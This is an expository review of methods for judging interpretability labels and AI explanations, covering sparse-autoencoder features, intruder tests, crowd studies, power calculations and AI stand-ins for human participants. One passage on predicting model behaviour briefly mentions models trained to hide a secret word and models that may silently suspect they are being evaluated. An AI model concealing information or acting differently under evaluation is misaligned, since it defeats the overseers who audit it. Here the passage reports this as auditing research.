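The eruption label fits only 90 of the 400 articles that activate the feature (23%), though it also fits only 10 articles that don't. "Natural disasters" fits 360 of the 400 (90%), but it also fits 240 articles that don't activate the feature. The annotator can't use the top ten articles to choose between the two labels, because all ten are about eruptions and every eruption is a natural disaster.

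A feature's strongest activations can cover a narrower subject than its weaker ones. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) show a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest activations concern the Space Shuttle, while its weaker ones cover a mixture of subjects. Their software displays the strongest activations by default, with a few words of context around each. Five doctoral students who tried it commonly asked to see the whole text. Some had found features linked to the model's errors but could not tell from the extracts whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong.

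### The interpretability illusion

A top-ten list also depends on the dataset it comes from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from several datasets by how strongly they activated the same neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about song titles, while those from Wikipedia were about history and began with dates. The top sentences from novels followed a third pattern. An annotator who used only one dataset could have confidently written a label that failed on another.

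The team then tested how easily people find patterns in such lists. Two annotators judged each list of ten sentences without knowing how the team had made it. Each list held the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, or sentences picked at random. A random direction mixes the activations of many neurons in arbitrary proportions. Annotators found a pattern 80% of the time for neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sentences.

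The random sentences work like a placebo explanation, and the 14% is how often people see a pattern where none exists. Allowing for that rate, roughly 77% of the neurons' lists had a real pattern, so most of the patterns the annotators saw were real. But random directions produced patterns just as often, and there is no particular reason to expect the model to use any of them. A clear pattern at the top of a neuron's list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents a concept.

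Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main causes. Each dataset contains only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write. BERT also places sentences with similar meanings close together in its internal space, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other. They found about 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the datasets, and they advise researchers to test a label on several datasets before trusting it.

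Sparse autoencoders have not removed the problem. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites later research in which labels scored about as well for features of a language model with random weights as for features of a trained one.

### Labels written from the whole ranking

An obvious remedy is to show the annotator weaker activations too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They used a language model as the annotator because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to read examples of each. The model labeled more than 500 features, sometimes from the strongest examples only and sometimes from a sample across the whole range of activations.

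The team scored each label on 200 passages. Half activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strength, and half did not. In a test called *detection*, another language model uses the label to predict whether each passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores 50% on either test.

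Labels written from the strongest examples were more specific than labels written from the whole range of activations. They were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that did, especially those that activated it weakly. Labels written from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller and their overall scores were higher. Some of them were too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues note that they would have missed the disadvantage of top-only labels if they had scored the labels only on the strongest examples.

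Testing labels on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also makes broad labels look better than they are. A typical feature activates on fewer than one passage in 10,000. A label that fits 90% of the passages that activate the feature and 1% of those that don't would score 94.5% on a balanced test. But if 100 of a million ordinary passages activate the feature, the label would fit 90 of them and about 10,000 others, so more than 99% of the passages it fits would not activate the feature.

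Automatic scores like these agree only partly with human ratings. When people rated how well 81 labels described particular passages, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Finding the odd text out

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separated these possibilities by removing the label. In their *intruder test*, a person sees five short texts, four of which activate the same feature with similar strength, and has to find the intruder, which does not activate it at all. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

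Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Accuracy was up to about 20% lower on weaker activations, but still well above chance. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Crowd workers, who know less about how such features behave, might do worse.

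The result suggests that even texts that activate a feature weakly usually have something in common. It does not show that they share the same thing as the strongly activating texts, because all four activating texts come from the same part of the ranking. A feature that responded strongly to eruptions and weakly to floods could score well at both levels. What the texts share may also be superficial. The test highlights the activating words in the four texts and random words in the intruder, so a person might find the intruder by noticing that the other four texts have the same word highlighted.

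In a second version of the test, all five texts activate the feature, four with similar strength and the intruder much more strongly or weakly. The language model Llama 3.1 found a very weak intruder among four very strong texts 51% of the time. When the four texts were weak, it essentially never beat chance, and it found a strong intruder among them only about 13% of the time.

The invented feature would produce this lopsided result. Readers could easily pick out a flood article among four about eruptions, but not an eruption article among articles about a flood, a storm, a drought and an earthquake. Weak activations with little in common would produce the same result, so the test does not show which explanation is right. Either way, the strongest examples differ noticeably from the rest, so they are a poor sample of everything that activates the feature.

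### Crowd workers and a thousand labels

Human studies usually test these labels on a neuron's top-ranked images, the same kind of evidence used to choose the labels. Researchers show people the images and ask whether the label matches, which can miss labels that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to Dalmatians, "dog" matches all of its top images, even though the neuron doesn't respond to most dogs.

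Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead measured how well a label predicts a neuron's activation across all images. They used the correlation coefficient:

ρ = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ_c)

Here *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on image *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the image contains what the label names and 0 otherwise. The letters with bars are averages, σ is the standard deviation, and *n* is the number of images. A correlation of 0 means the label does not help predict the activation, and 1 means it predicts the activation perfectly.

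Checking a single label on all 50,000 images would have cost about $600. The team cut this to 72 cents by showing workers 90 images per label. A random 90 would often contain no example of the labelled thing, so the team favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and that an image-recognition model rated as likely to match the label, then weighted the results to correct for this choice. Two workers judged each image.

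The study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, produced by five automatic labelling methods for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, so a typical label was only slightly informative about when its neuron would activate. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods based on language models did poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods focusing on the images that activated each neuron most strongly, which led to labels too specific to cover weaker activations.

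The correlations were low for other reasons too. Workers in a pilot study made mistakes on about 13% of images. Every label in the main study named a single concept, although many neurons respond to several. In a separate automatic test, allowing one method to combine concepts raised its average from 0.18 to 0.29 on one of the classifiers. The five methods also differ in ways other than which images they use, so the study does not isolate the effect of basing labels on only the top images rather than the whole range.

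### Whether the top shows the clearest meaning

Researchers can reasonably defend relying on top examples because strong activations contribute more to the model's internal activity and should show most clearly what a feature is for. Weak activations may be side effects of how the network works. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves suggest that top examples might describe sparse autoencoder features better than they describe neurons, because each feature is more likely to have a single meaning.

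The broad label "natural disasters" is better than the narrow label "volcanic eruptions" for predicting whether the invented feature will activate, but worse for predicting how strongly. If an activation counts only as on or off, "natural disasters" has a correlation of 0.72 with the feature and "volcanic eruptions" has 0.44. If the activation is instead 10 for every article in the strong group, 4 in the medium group and 1 in the weak group, "natural disasters" has a correlation of 0.54 and "volcanic eruptions" has 0.71.

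The intruder test partly supports the defence, since people recognised the intruder most easily among the strongest activations. But they also did better than chance on weak activations, which counts against treating those as noise. The crowd study is stronger evidence against the defence. Its measure takes activation strength into account, which should favour labels based on the top images, yet the method that fitted the whole range of activations still did best. That study tested neurons, however, so the results could differ for sparse autoencoder features.

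The defence also assumes that a clear pattern reflects a meaning the model uses, but the random directions in BERT produced clear patterns that reflected no such meaning. Top examples can therefore support the claim that, in a given dataset, a feature activates most strongly on articles about eruptions. To claim that the feature detects eruptions, a researcher also needs to know what else activates it, which articles about eruptions do not, and whether the pattern holds in other datasets.

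### Experts and 16,384 features

Newer tools show annotators more of the ranking. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes software that displays 20 examples for each feature, five from each quarter of the range of strength. The software also shows labels from three language models and scores each label in three ways, including detection and fuzzing.

Three researchers with experience in interpretability used a classifier to help sort all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2. Each had about two hours, enough to give a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand. The classifier, trained on those decisions, sorted the rest. In the combined results, the labels explained 45% to 51% of the features well. Another 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning their examples had no coherent pattern.

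Those shares are rough. Kim and colleagues made reference labels for 233 of the features, and the experts' own decisions matched these labels far better than the classifiers' did. Averaged over five categories, the experts' F1 scores were 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' were 0.23 to 0.29. The classifiers may do better on ordinary features, because the software had steered the experts towards difficult ones. The reference labels also have a weakness, because the person who settled them had read a language model's reasoning about each feature.

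Automatic scores would have been a poor substitute for the experts. A rule that used only the software's standard score thresholds classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and 10% as noisy. With the experts involved, the software classed between 67% and 87% as noisy. The experts saw examples from the whole range, but no group saw only the top examples, so the study does not measure how much the wider sample helped.

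The order in which experts read the material may also have mattered, though three people are too few to establish an effect. One expert read the phrases that the machine-written labels had in common before looking at the examples. For one feature, this expert searched for the idea of something "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels. A closer look later turned up phrases such as "citation omitted", and the expert reversed the decision, as happened with two other features. The two experts who looked at the examples first did not have this problem. The advice to read the examples first takes no extra work to follow.

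Annotators can't detect some faults by reading examples of a single feature, no matter how many they read. One expert compared two features and saw that the first activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second activated only on "state". Each feature's label looked accurate on its own, and only the comparison revealed the first feature's odd exception.

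An accurate label can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann found only 235 different labels among those that specialists had written by hand for 722 features of two language models. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. Reporting that a model uses its "plural nouns" feature therefore does not identify which feature it uses. The 82% may be unusually high, because many of these features concern closely related points of grammar. The specialists also added notes to 70 of the features, and more than half of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "sometimes", which readers do not see if they are given only the label.

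### Predicting what a model will do

If labels explain a model, they should help someone predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using behaviours that arose in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for the numbers returned by a short program with parameters called "max" and "min", answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the team renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

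The team collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behavior, and ran every edit to find out which claims were true. It then asked other AI models to estimate the probability that each claim was true. Some of these models saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The sparse autoencoder tool lists the most active features at chosen words, with labels from a public website. The activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and the natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation.

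The table shows how well the predictors separated true claims from false ones. Each figure is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Sparse autoencoder | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
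| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any predictor's results, and two made Gemini's worse. Every predictor could read the conversation, so the comparison measures only what the tools added. The predictors did respond to the tools' output. With the sparse autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect, which was wrong for the true claims and right for the false ones.

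The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and an investigator had to discover it. The hidden word can show up in a tool's output, where it is easy to spot because it appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread the program, however, the cause was already visible in the prompt. A list of active features might include one for ranges and one for parameter names, but would not show that one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues looked in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and found one for only 0.6% of the true claims they examined.

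The team used existing labels for the sparse autoencoder, so the experiment does not show whether more accurate ones would have helped. It also covered only behaviours that researchers can investigate by editing the prompt. The tools may be more useful where no such test is possible, such as finding out whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. All the predictors were AI models, and people might respond differently. They might gain more from the labels if they are worse than models at spotting causes in a long conversation, or they might find hundreds of short labels harder to use. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, seeing the working helped language models judge an answer but did not help students.

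## How many cases and how many annotators a claim needs

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead because they are a poor sample of everything that activates it. Printed examples of any kind of explanation can mislead for the same reason. What readers can infer from them about the other explanations depends on how many cases the researcher looked at and how the researcher chose them.

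### What ten good examples show

Suppose a developer draws ten explanations at random from a moderation queue and finds all ten useful. If the true share of useful explanations is *p*, the chance of this result is p¹⁰. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes any value of *p* for which this chance is below 2.5%, so its lower end is about 0.69. Almost a third of the explanations in the queue could therefore still be not useful.

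A larger sample narrows the interval. With 30 good cases out of 30, it starts at 88%, and with 100 out of 100, it starts at 96%. A single failure widens the interval a lot, so nine good cases out of ten give one from 55% to almost 100%.

These intervals apply only to random samples. The newspaper's developer read the ten highest-scoring comments, which are weak evidence about explanations further down the list.

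They also don't apply if the developer chooses which cases to print. Suppose only 30% of the explanations are useful. The chance that ten random ones are all useless is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a developer who looks at ten will find at least one useful example to print about 97% of the time. Finding three is only slightly harder if the developer keeps looking.

| Share of explanations that are useful | Chance of three good ones among 10 | Among 20 | Among 50 |
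|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 32% | 89% |
| 30% | 62% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A reader who sees three good examples does not know which row or column they came from. Calculating a confidence interval requires knowing how likely each case was to end up in the sample. For hand-picked cases, that depends on how many others the author saw and rejected, which papers rarely report. Three good examples out of three printed therefore do not provide an estimate of the success rate, even one with a wide margin of error.

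Hand-picking an example doesn't weaken a claim that something can happen. The hunting-bow sentence is good evidence that a search model can take "bow" in the wrong sense, no matter how many rankings Leonhardt and colleagues read before they found it.

### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether an outside auditor could catch a company that shows only convenient explanations. In their opening example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have been accepted if she had been male. The bank had said it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the second explanation.

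Under their general definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if the company's procedure could have produced one that ranks higher by the company's own criterion. The definition leaves out motive, so an honest mistake would count too.

The team tested detection on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records. A hypothetical company avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status, and did not disclose this. The auditor had the model, the code and the stated criterion for choosing explanations. When that criterion was the size of the changes to a person's details, the auditor could see that the company had passed over better explanations. When it was the number of details changed, many explanations tied. The auditor then found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but found evidence of the avoidance in eight of the first 100.

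That result is about what we would expect by chance. If a problem is visible in 8% of cases, a random sample of ten will show no sign of it 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). An auditor needs to inspect 36 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Manipulation is harder to detect when auditors know less. The software that generated the explanations searches randomly, so two runs can give different results even without manipulation. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between runs that avoided the sensitive details and runs that did not. In 25 of them, the runs that avoided those details needed fewer changes on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better by that measure. A company can also inspect its explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the one it prefers. If the auditor has only the explanations, the team considers detection infeasible under almost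 all realistic conditions.

This study concerns the choice between several explanations of one decision, whereas a paper's author usually chooses between cases. But someone reading three printed examples is in much the same position as the auditor who has only the explanations. The team recommends reproducible, standardised procedures instead of trying to detect selection later. For case inspection, an author can do this with little effort by fixing a rule for choosing the cases before seeing any explanations, then publishing every case the rule selects.

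### Detecting a difference between two groups

A human study needs more data the smaller the improvement it is looking for. If *p* is accuracy without the explanation and *q* is accuracy with it, the approximate number of judgements needed in each condition is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and squaring their unrounded sum gives 7.85.

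For a rise from 80% to 85%, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05² gives 115, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 900 judgements per condition. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take only about 200 per condition, but detecting a rise to 82.5% would take about 3,800.

The same formula shows what a finished study could have missed. Amarasinghe and colleagues had 500 payments per condition and accuracy near 82%, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions was about 2.4 percentage points. A real difference had to be 2.8 standard errors, or about seven points, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would have missed a real gain of five points almost half the time, and a gain of three points about three times in four.

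The study was much weaker on missed fraud, which matters most, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments. The share of frauds caught had to change by about 23 points for the study to have the same 80% chance of detecting the change.

A non-significant result does not show that an explanation has no effect. Accuracy with LIME was one percentage point higher than with the score alone, with a 95% interval from about four points worse to six points better. This interval rules out a large benefit, but a smaller one that a retailer might want is still possible.

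### Several judgements from one person

These calculations treat every judgement as independent. In practice, a careful annotator tends to be right on many items and a hurried one wrong on many, so the tenth judgement from one person adds less information than the first judgement from someone new. The usual correction divides the number of judgements by

1 + (m − 1)r

where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If 25 people make eight judgements each and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 1.7, and 200 judgements carry the information of about 118 independent ones. Asking the same 25 people for more judgements can never raise that figure above 250, which is 25 divided by 0.1. Recruiting more people would.

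The false-trust study by Palod and colleagues had this design. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with arguments for and against the AI's answer than with the answer alone. If the 200 judgements in each condition are treated as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3 to +16. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard error rises to 6.4 points and the interval runs from −6 to +19, so the two-sided explanation may have helped a great deal or done some harm.

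Palod and colleagues give no significance tests or confidence intervals for their comparisons, although they call some of the differences significant in their introduction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 6.6 points, they would have needed about 880 independent judgements per condition, or about 187 people judging eight answers each.

Splitting the data further makes the estimates even less certain. The team also compared conditions separately by whether people said they already knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem, or could not solve it. When people said they knew the answer, accuracy with the two-sided explanation was 61.5%, which would match eight correct answers out of 13. If that was the count, the interval around that accuracy runs from 32% to 86%.

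The correction works differently when the same people take part in every condition, as the fraud analysts did. A skilled analyst then raises accuracy in all conditions, so skill mostly cancels out of the comparison. But people may respond differently to explanations, and those differences do not cancel out. With three analysts, one who finds the explanations confusing can decide the result.

### People, items and order

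Random assignment gives each participant the same chance of being in any condition, so differences in skill or motivation between conditions arise only by chance, which the confidence interval allows for. This works well only with enough participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they had to randomise the payments instead.

When people take part in several conditions, the order of the conditions should vary across participants, as it did for the Snapchat moderators but not for the fraud analysts. Three conditions have six possible orders, and a researcher can assign each order to a sixth of the participants.

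The number of items matters as much as the number of people. If 1,000 moderators judge the same two comments, the study measures the effect of two explanations precisely but provides little evidence about any others. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. They sensibly fixed the first four to keep differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. But two of those four had right answers and two had wrong ones, so half of all the judgements about wrong answers concern just two problems. One unusually convincing explanation could have shifted the results for a whole condition.

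A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of variation into account. A simple version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bE + u + v

Here *p* is the chance that a judgement is correct, *E* is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 if not, and *b* is the effect of the explanation. Each person has their own *u*, which is higher for better annotators, and each item has its own *v*, which is higher for easier items. The model treats the people and items as samples from larger groups and estimates how much they vary. Researchers can add terms that let the effect of the explanation differ between people and between items. The interval around *b* then widens if the benefit comes from only a few people or items, as it should if the claim is about annotators and items outside the study.

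### Datasets that can test usefulness

A large, well-randomised study is still uninformative if explanations are of no use in the task. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues judged only 17 of 53 language datasets suitable for measuring reliance. They rejected a dataset of health claims, for example, because each claim came with a professional fact-checker's report on it, and a new claim would have no such report.

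Of the 17 datasets that passed, the team kept the six where a mistake could do more than slight harm, then dropped two of those for poor quality. The remaining four cover medical evidence, scientific claims, non-disclosure agreements and Indian court cases. The widely quoted result that only four of more than 50 datasets are suitable therefore depends on requiring a task where mistakes could do more than slight harm.

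Their last condition is that the model should be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it can work alone. The team tested the four datasets with Flan-T5-3B, a small model from 2022, and found it too weak on the medical evidence to justify pairing it with people. Much stronger models now exist, so a dataset that was too hard then may be too easy today. The team recommends checking this again before each study.

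The non-disclosure agreements come from the team's own experiment, in which explanations did not improve decisions. Participants with legal or administrative training had seven minutes to decide whether a statement agreed with a contract. The team collected 1,108 judgements across five versions of the task, with 35 to 40 people in each version and up to six contracts per person.

| What participants could see | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
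|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| Also a "don't know" option, a role to play and a work record | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Also feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| All of these, plus highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| All of these, plus influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

In every version, people working with the AI scored at least 9.5 points lower on F1 than the AI alone, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction.

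The last column is weak evidence that highlights cause over-reliance. People caught 26.9% of the AI's errors without highlights and 14.8% with them, but the AI was rarely wrong, so these percentages match only seven correct answers out of 26 and four out of 27. A difference of three answers could easily be chance. The table contains one significant improvement, which came from feedback (p = 0.03), but the test treats all judgements as independent. With six judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the p-value would be about 0.08.

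A follow-up exposed another problem with judgements of this kind. The team gave 43 people only contracts that the AI had got wrong, and warned them that its answers were probably wrong. Several participants insisted that the reference labels were mistaken. One of the researchers re-examined 29 examples and changed the label in 11 of them, which raised the participants' F1 on those examples from 34.9% to 79.4%. The researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning, which biases the second figure upward. Even so, researchers measure over-reliance on items where the model disagrees with the reference label, and those labels are the most likely to be wrong, as in ImageNet. Checking them before the study starts would cost much less than recruiting more people.

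### AI models in place of participants

Two conditions with 900 judgements each would take people 106 hours, at an average of 212 seconds per contract. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to simulate the participants.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated five published human studies with 14 AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They expected the models to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to match people's scores. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

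That is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways. One order gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a model that ordered the conditions at random would score 0.5 or more half the time.

The study closest to annotation asked people to classify census records with no AI advice, with advice and highlighted features, or with advice and similar examples. People did best with examples, next best with no advice and worst with highlights. Nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, which with three conditions means they swapped two neighbours in the order. Both neighbouring pairs include the condition without advice, so a researcher relying on any of those nine models would have been wrong about whether one of the two kinds of assistance was better than none. Even a correct order would not have isolated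 the effect of the explanation, because the comparison condition had no AI advice either.

Kenny and colleagues also tried a task with written biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations could improve them only a little, and the team moved the results to an appendix. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to simulate people labelling text.

Their analysis shows when the order can be wrong. Suppose people are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with one. A model can score far higher than people and still get the order right if its scores are too high by a similar amount in both conditions. But if it scores 12 points too high without the explanation and five with it, it gets 92% and 90%, and the explanation appears to do harm. The order will be right when the difference between the model's two errors is smaller than the real gap. Stand-ins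 are therefore most dependable for large effects, which a fairly small human study could also detect.

Asking a model more often does not solve this. The team found that 100 responses were usually enough to recover 93% of the pairwise comparisons in the model's own ranking from all its responses, not in people's ranking. Repeated answers from one model also vary for different reasons than answers from different people. The reported confidence intervals treat the order in each human study as certain, although the three groups in one study had similar accuracy (63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%).

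*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to test written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made 2,730 judgements, all based on the same 60 weeks of data. When estimating how far off each forecast was, they were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo written for a different week. In another task, where the team had corrupted the input data, the judges flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation but only 15% with one.

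The placebo and the treatment of null results are strengths of this design. The team considered effects within roughly five percentage points either way too small to matter, and calculated the probability that the true effect fell in that range. They needed a probability of 95% to conclude that there was no meaningful effect, but report about 35% for one comparison in the forecast-error task. They therefore found no benefit in accuracy but didn't show that there was none.

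The 2,730 judgements also came from only two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The statistical model treats the 60 weeks as a sample but the judges as fixed, so its conclusions apply to those two judges and not to readers in general. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with people are still necessary, and suspect that people would be misled even more. That is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues' experiment with maths problems gives reason not to infer people's responses from those of AI judges.

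AI participants are useful for finding unclear instructions and for narrowing ten candidate explanations to two or three. Neither paper proposes replacing people with them.

### From inspection to a preregistered study

The newspaper's developer could proceed in three stages. In the first, the developer inspects explanations for 100 comments drawn at random from the moderators' queue. Two people judge each explanation against written criteria, and the developer publishes all 100. If 70 are useful, the confidence interval runs from 60% to 79%. The developer should also read as many explanations of wrong scores as possible. These need not be chosen at random, because the aim is to find faults, not to estimate how common they are. The developer should fix any faults found before spending money on participants.

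The next step is a pilot with perhaps ten moderators. It shows whether they understand the instructions, how long each comment takes, and how strongly one person's judgements are correlated. It can't show whether the explanations work, because with 100 judgements per condition and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on a difference is about 11 points. The developer should therefore base the size of the main study on the smallest improvement that would justify adding the explanation, rather than on the improvement seen in the pilot.

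Before collecting any data for the main study, the developer preregisters a plan by recording it publicly. Moderators see each comment with the model's label and score alone, with a real explanation added, or with a placebo explanation added. If there are too few moderators for separate groups, each one works in all three conditions, in varied order and with different comments in each. The developer assigns the comments so that each one appears in every condition across moderators.

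The plan specifies one main measure, because a team that tests five independent measures at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The main measure should come from the moderators' work, because a proxy can become less useful once developers optimize for it. Schuff and colleagues found that automatic scores on a public leaderboard became less informative the more developers used them. The plan also specifies the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and when to stop collecting data. Checking the results five times during the study and stopping at the first significant one raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

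The need to measure over-reliance may determine the size of the study. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often moderators repeat the model's wrong labels, the developer needs about 385 judgements of wrongly labelled comments per condition. If the model is wrong on a fifth of comments, moderators would have to judge about 1,900 comments per condition. The developer could save time by including extra wrongly labelled comments, and weight the results back to the real error rate before reporting overall accuracy.

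Finally, the plan states what result would count against the explanation. With 900 independent judgements per condition and no real effect, the interval would typically run from about −4 to +4 points. If the developer has said in advance that only a gain of at least five points is worth having, that interval is a reason to leave the explanation out.
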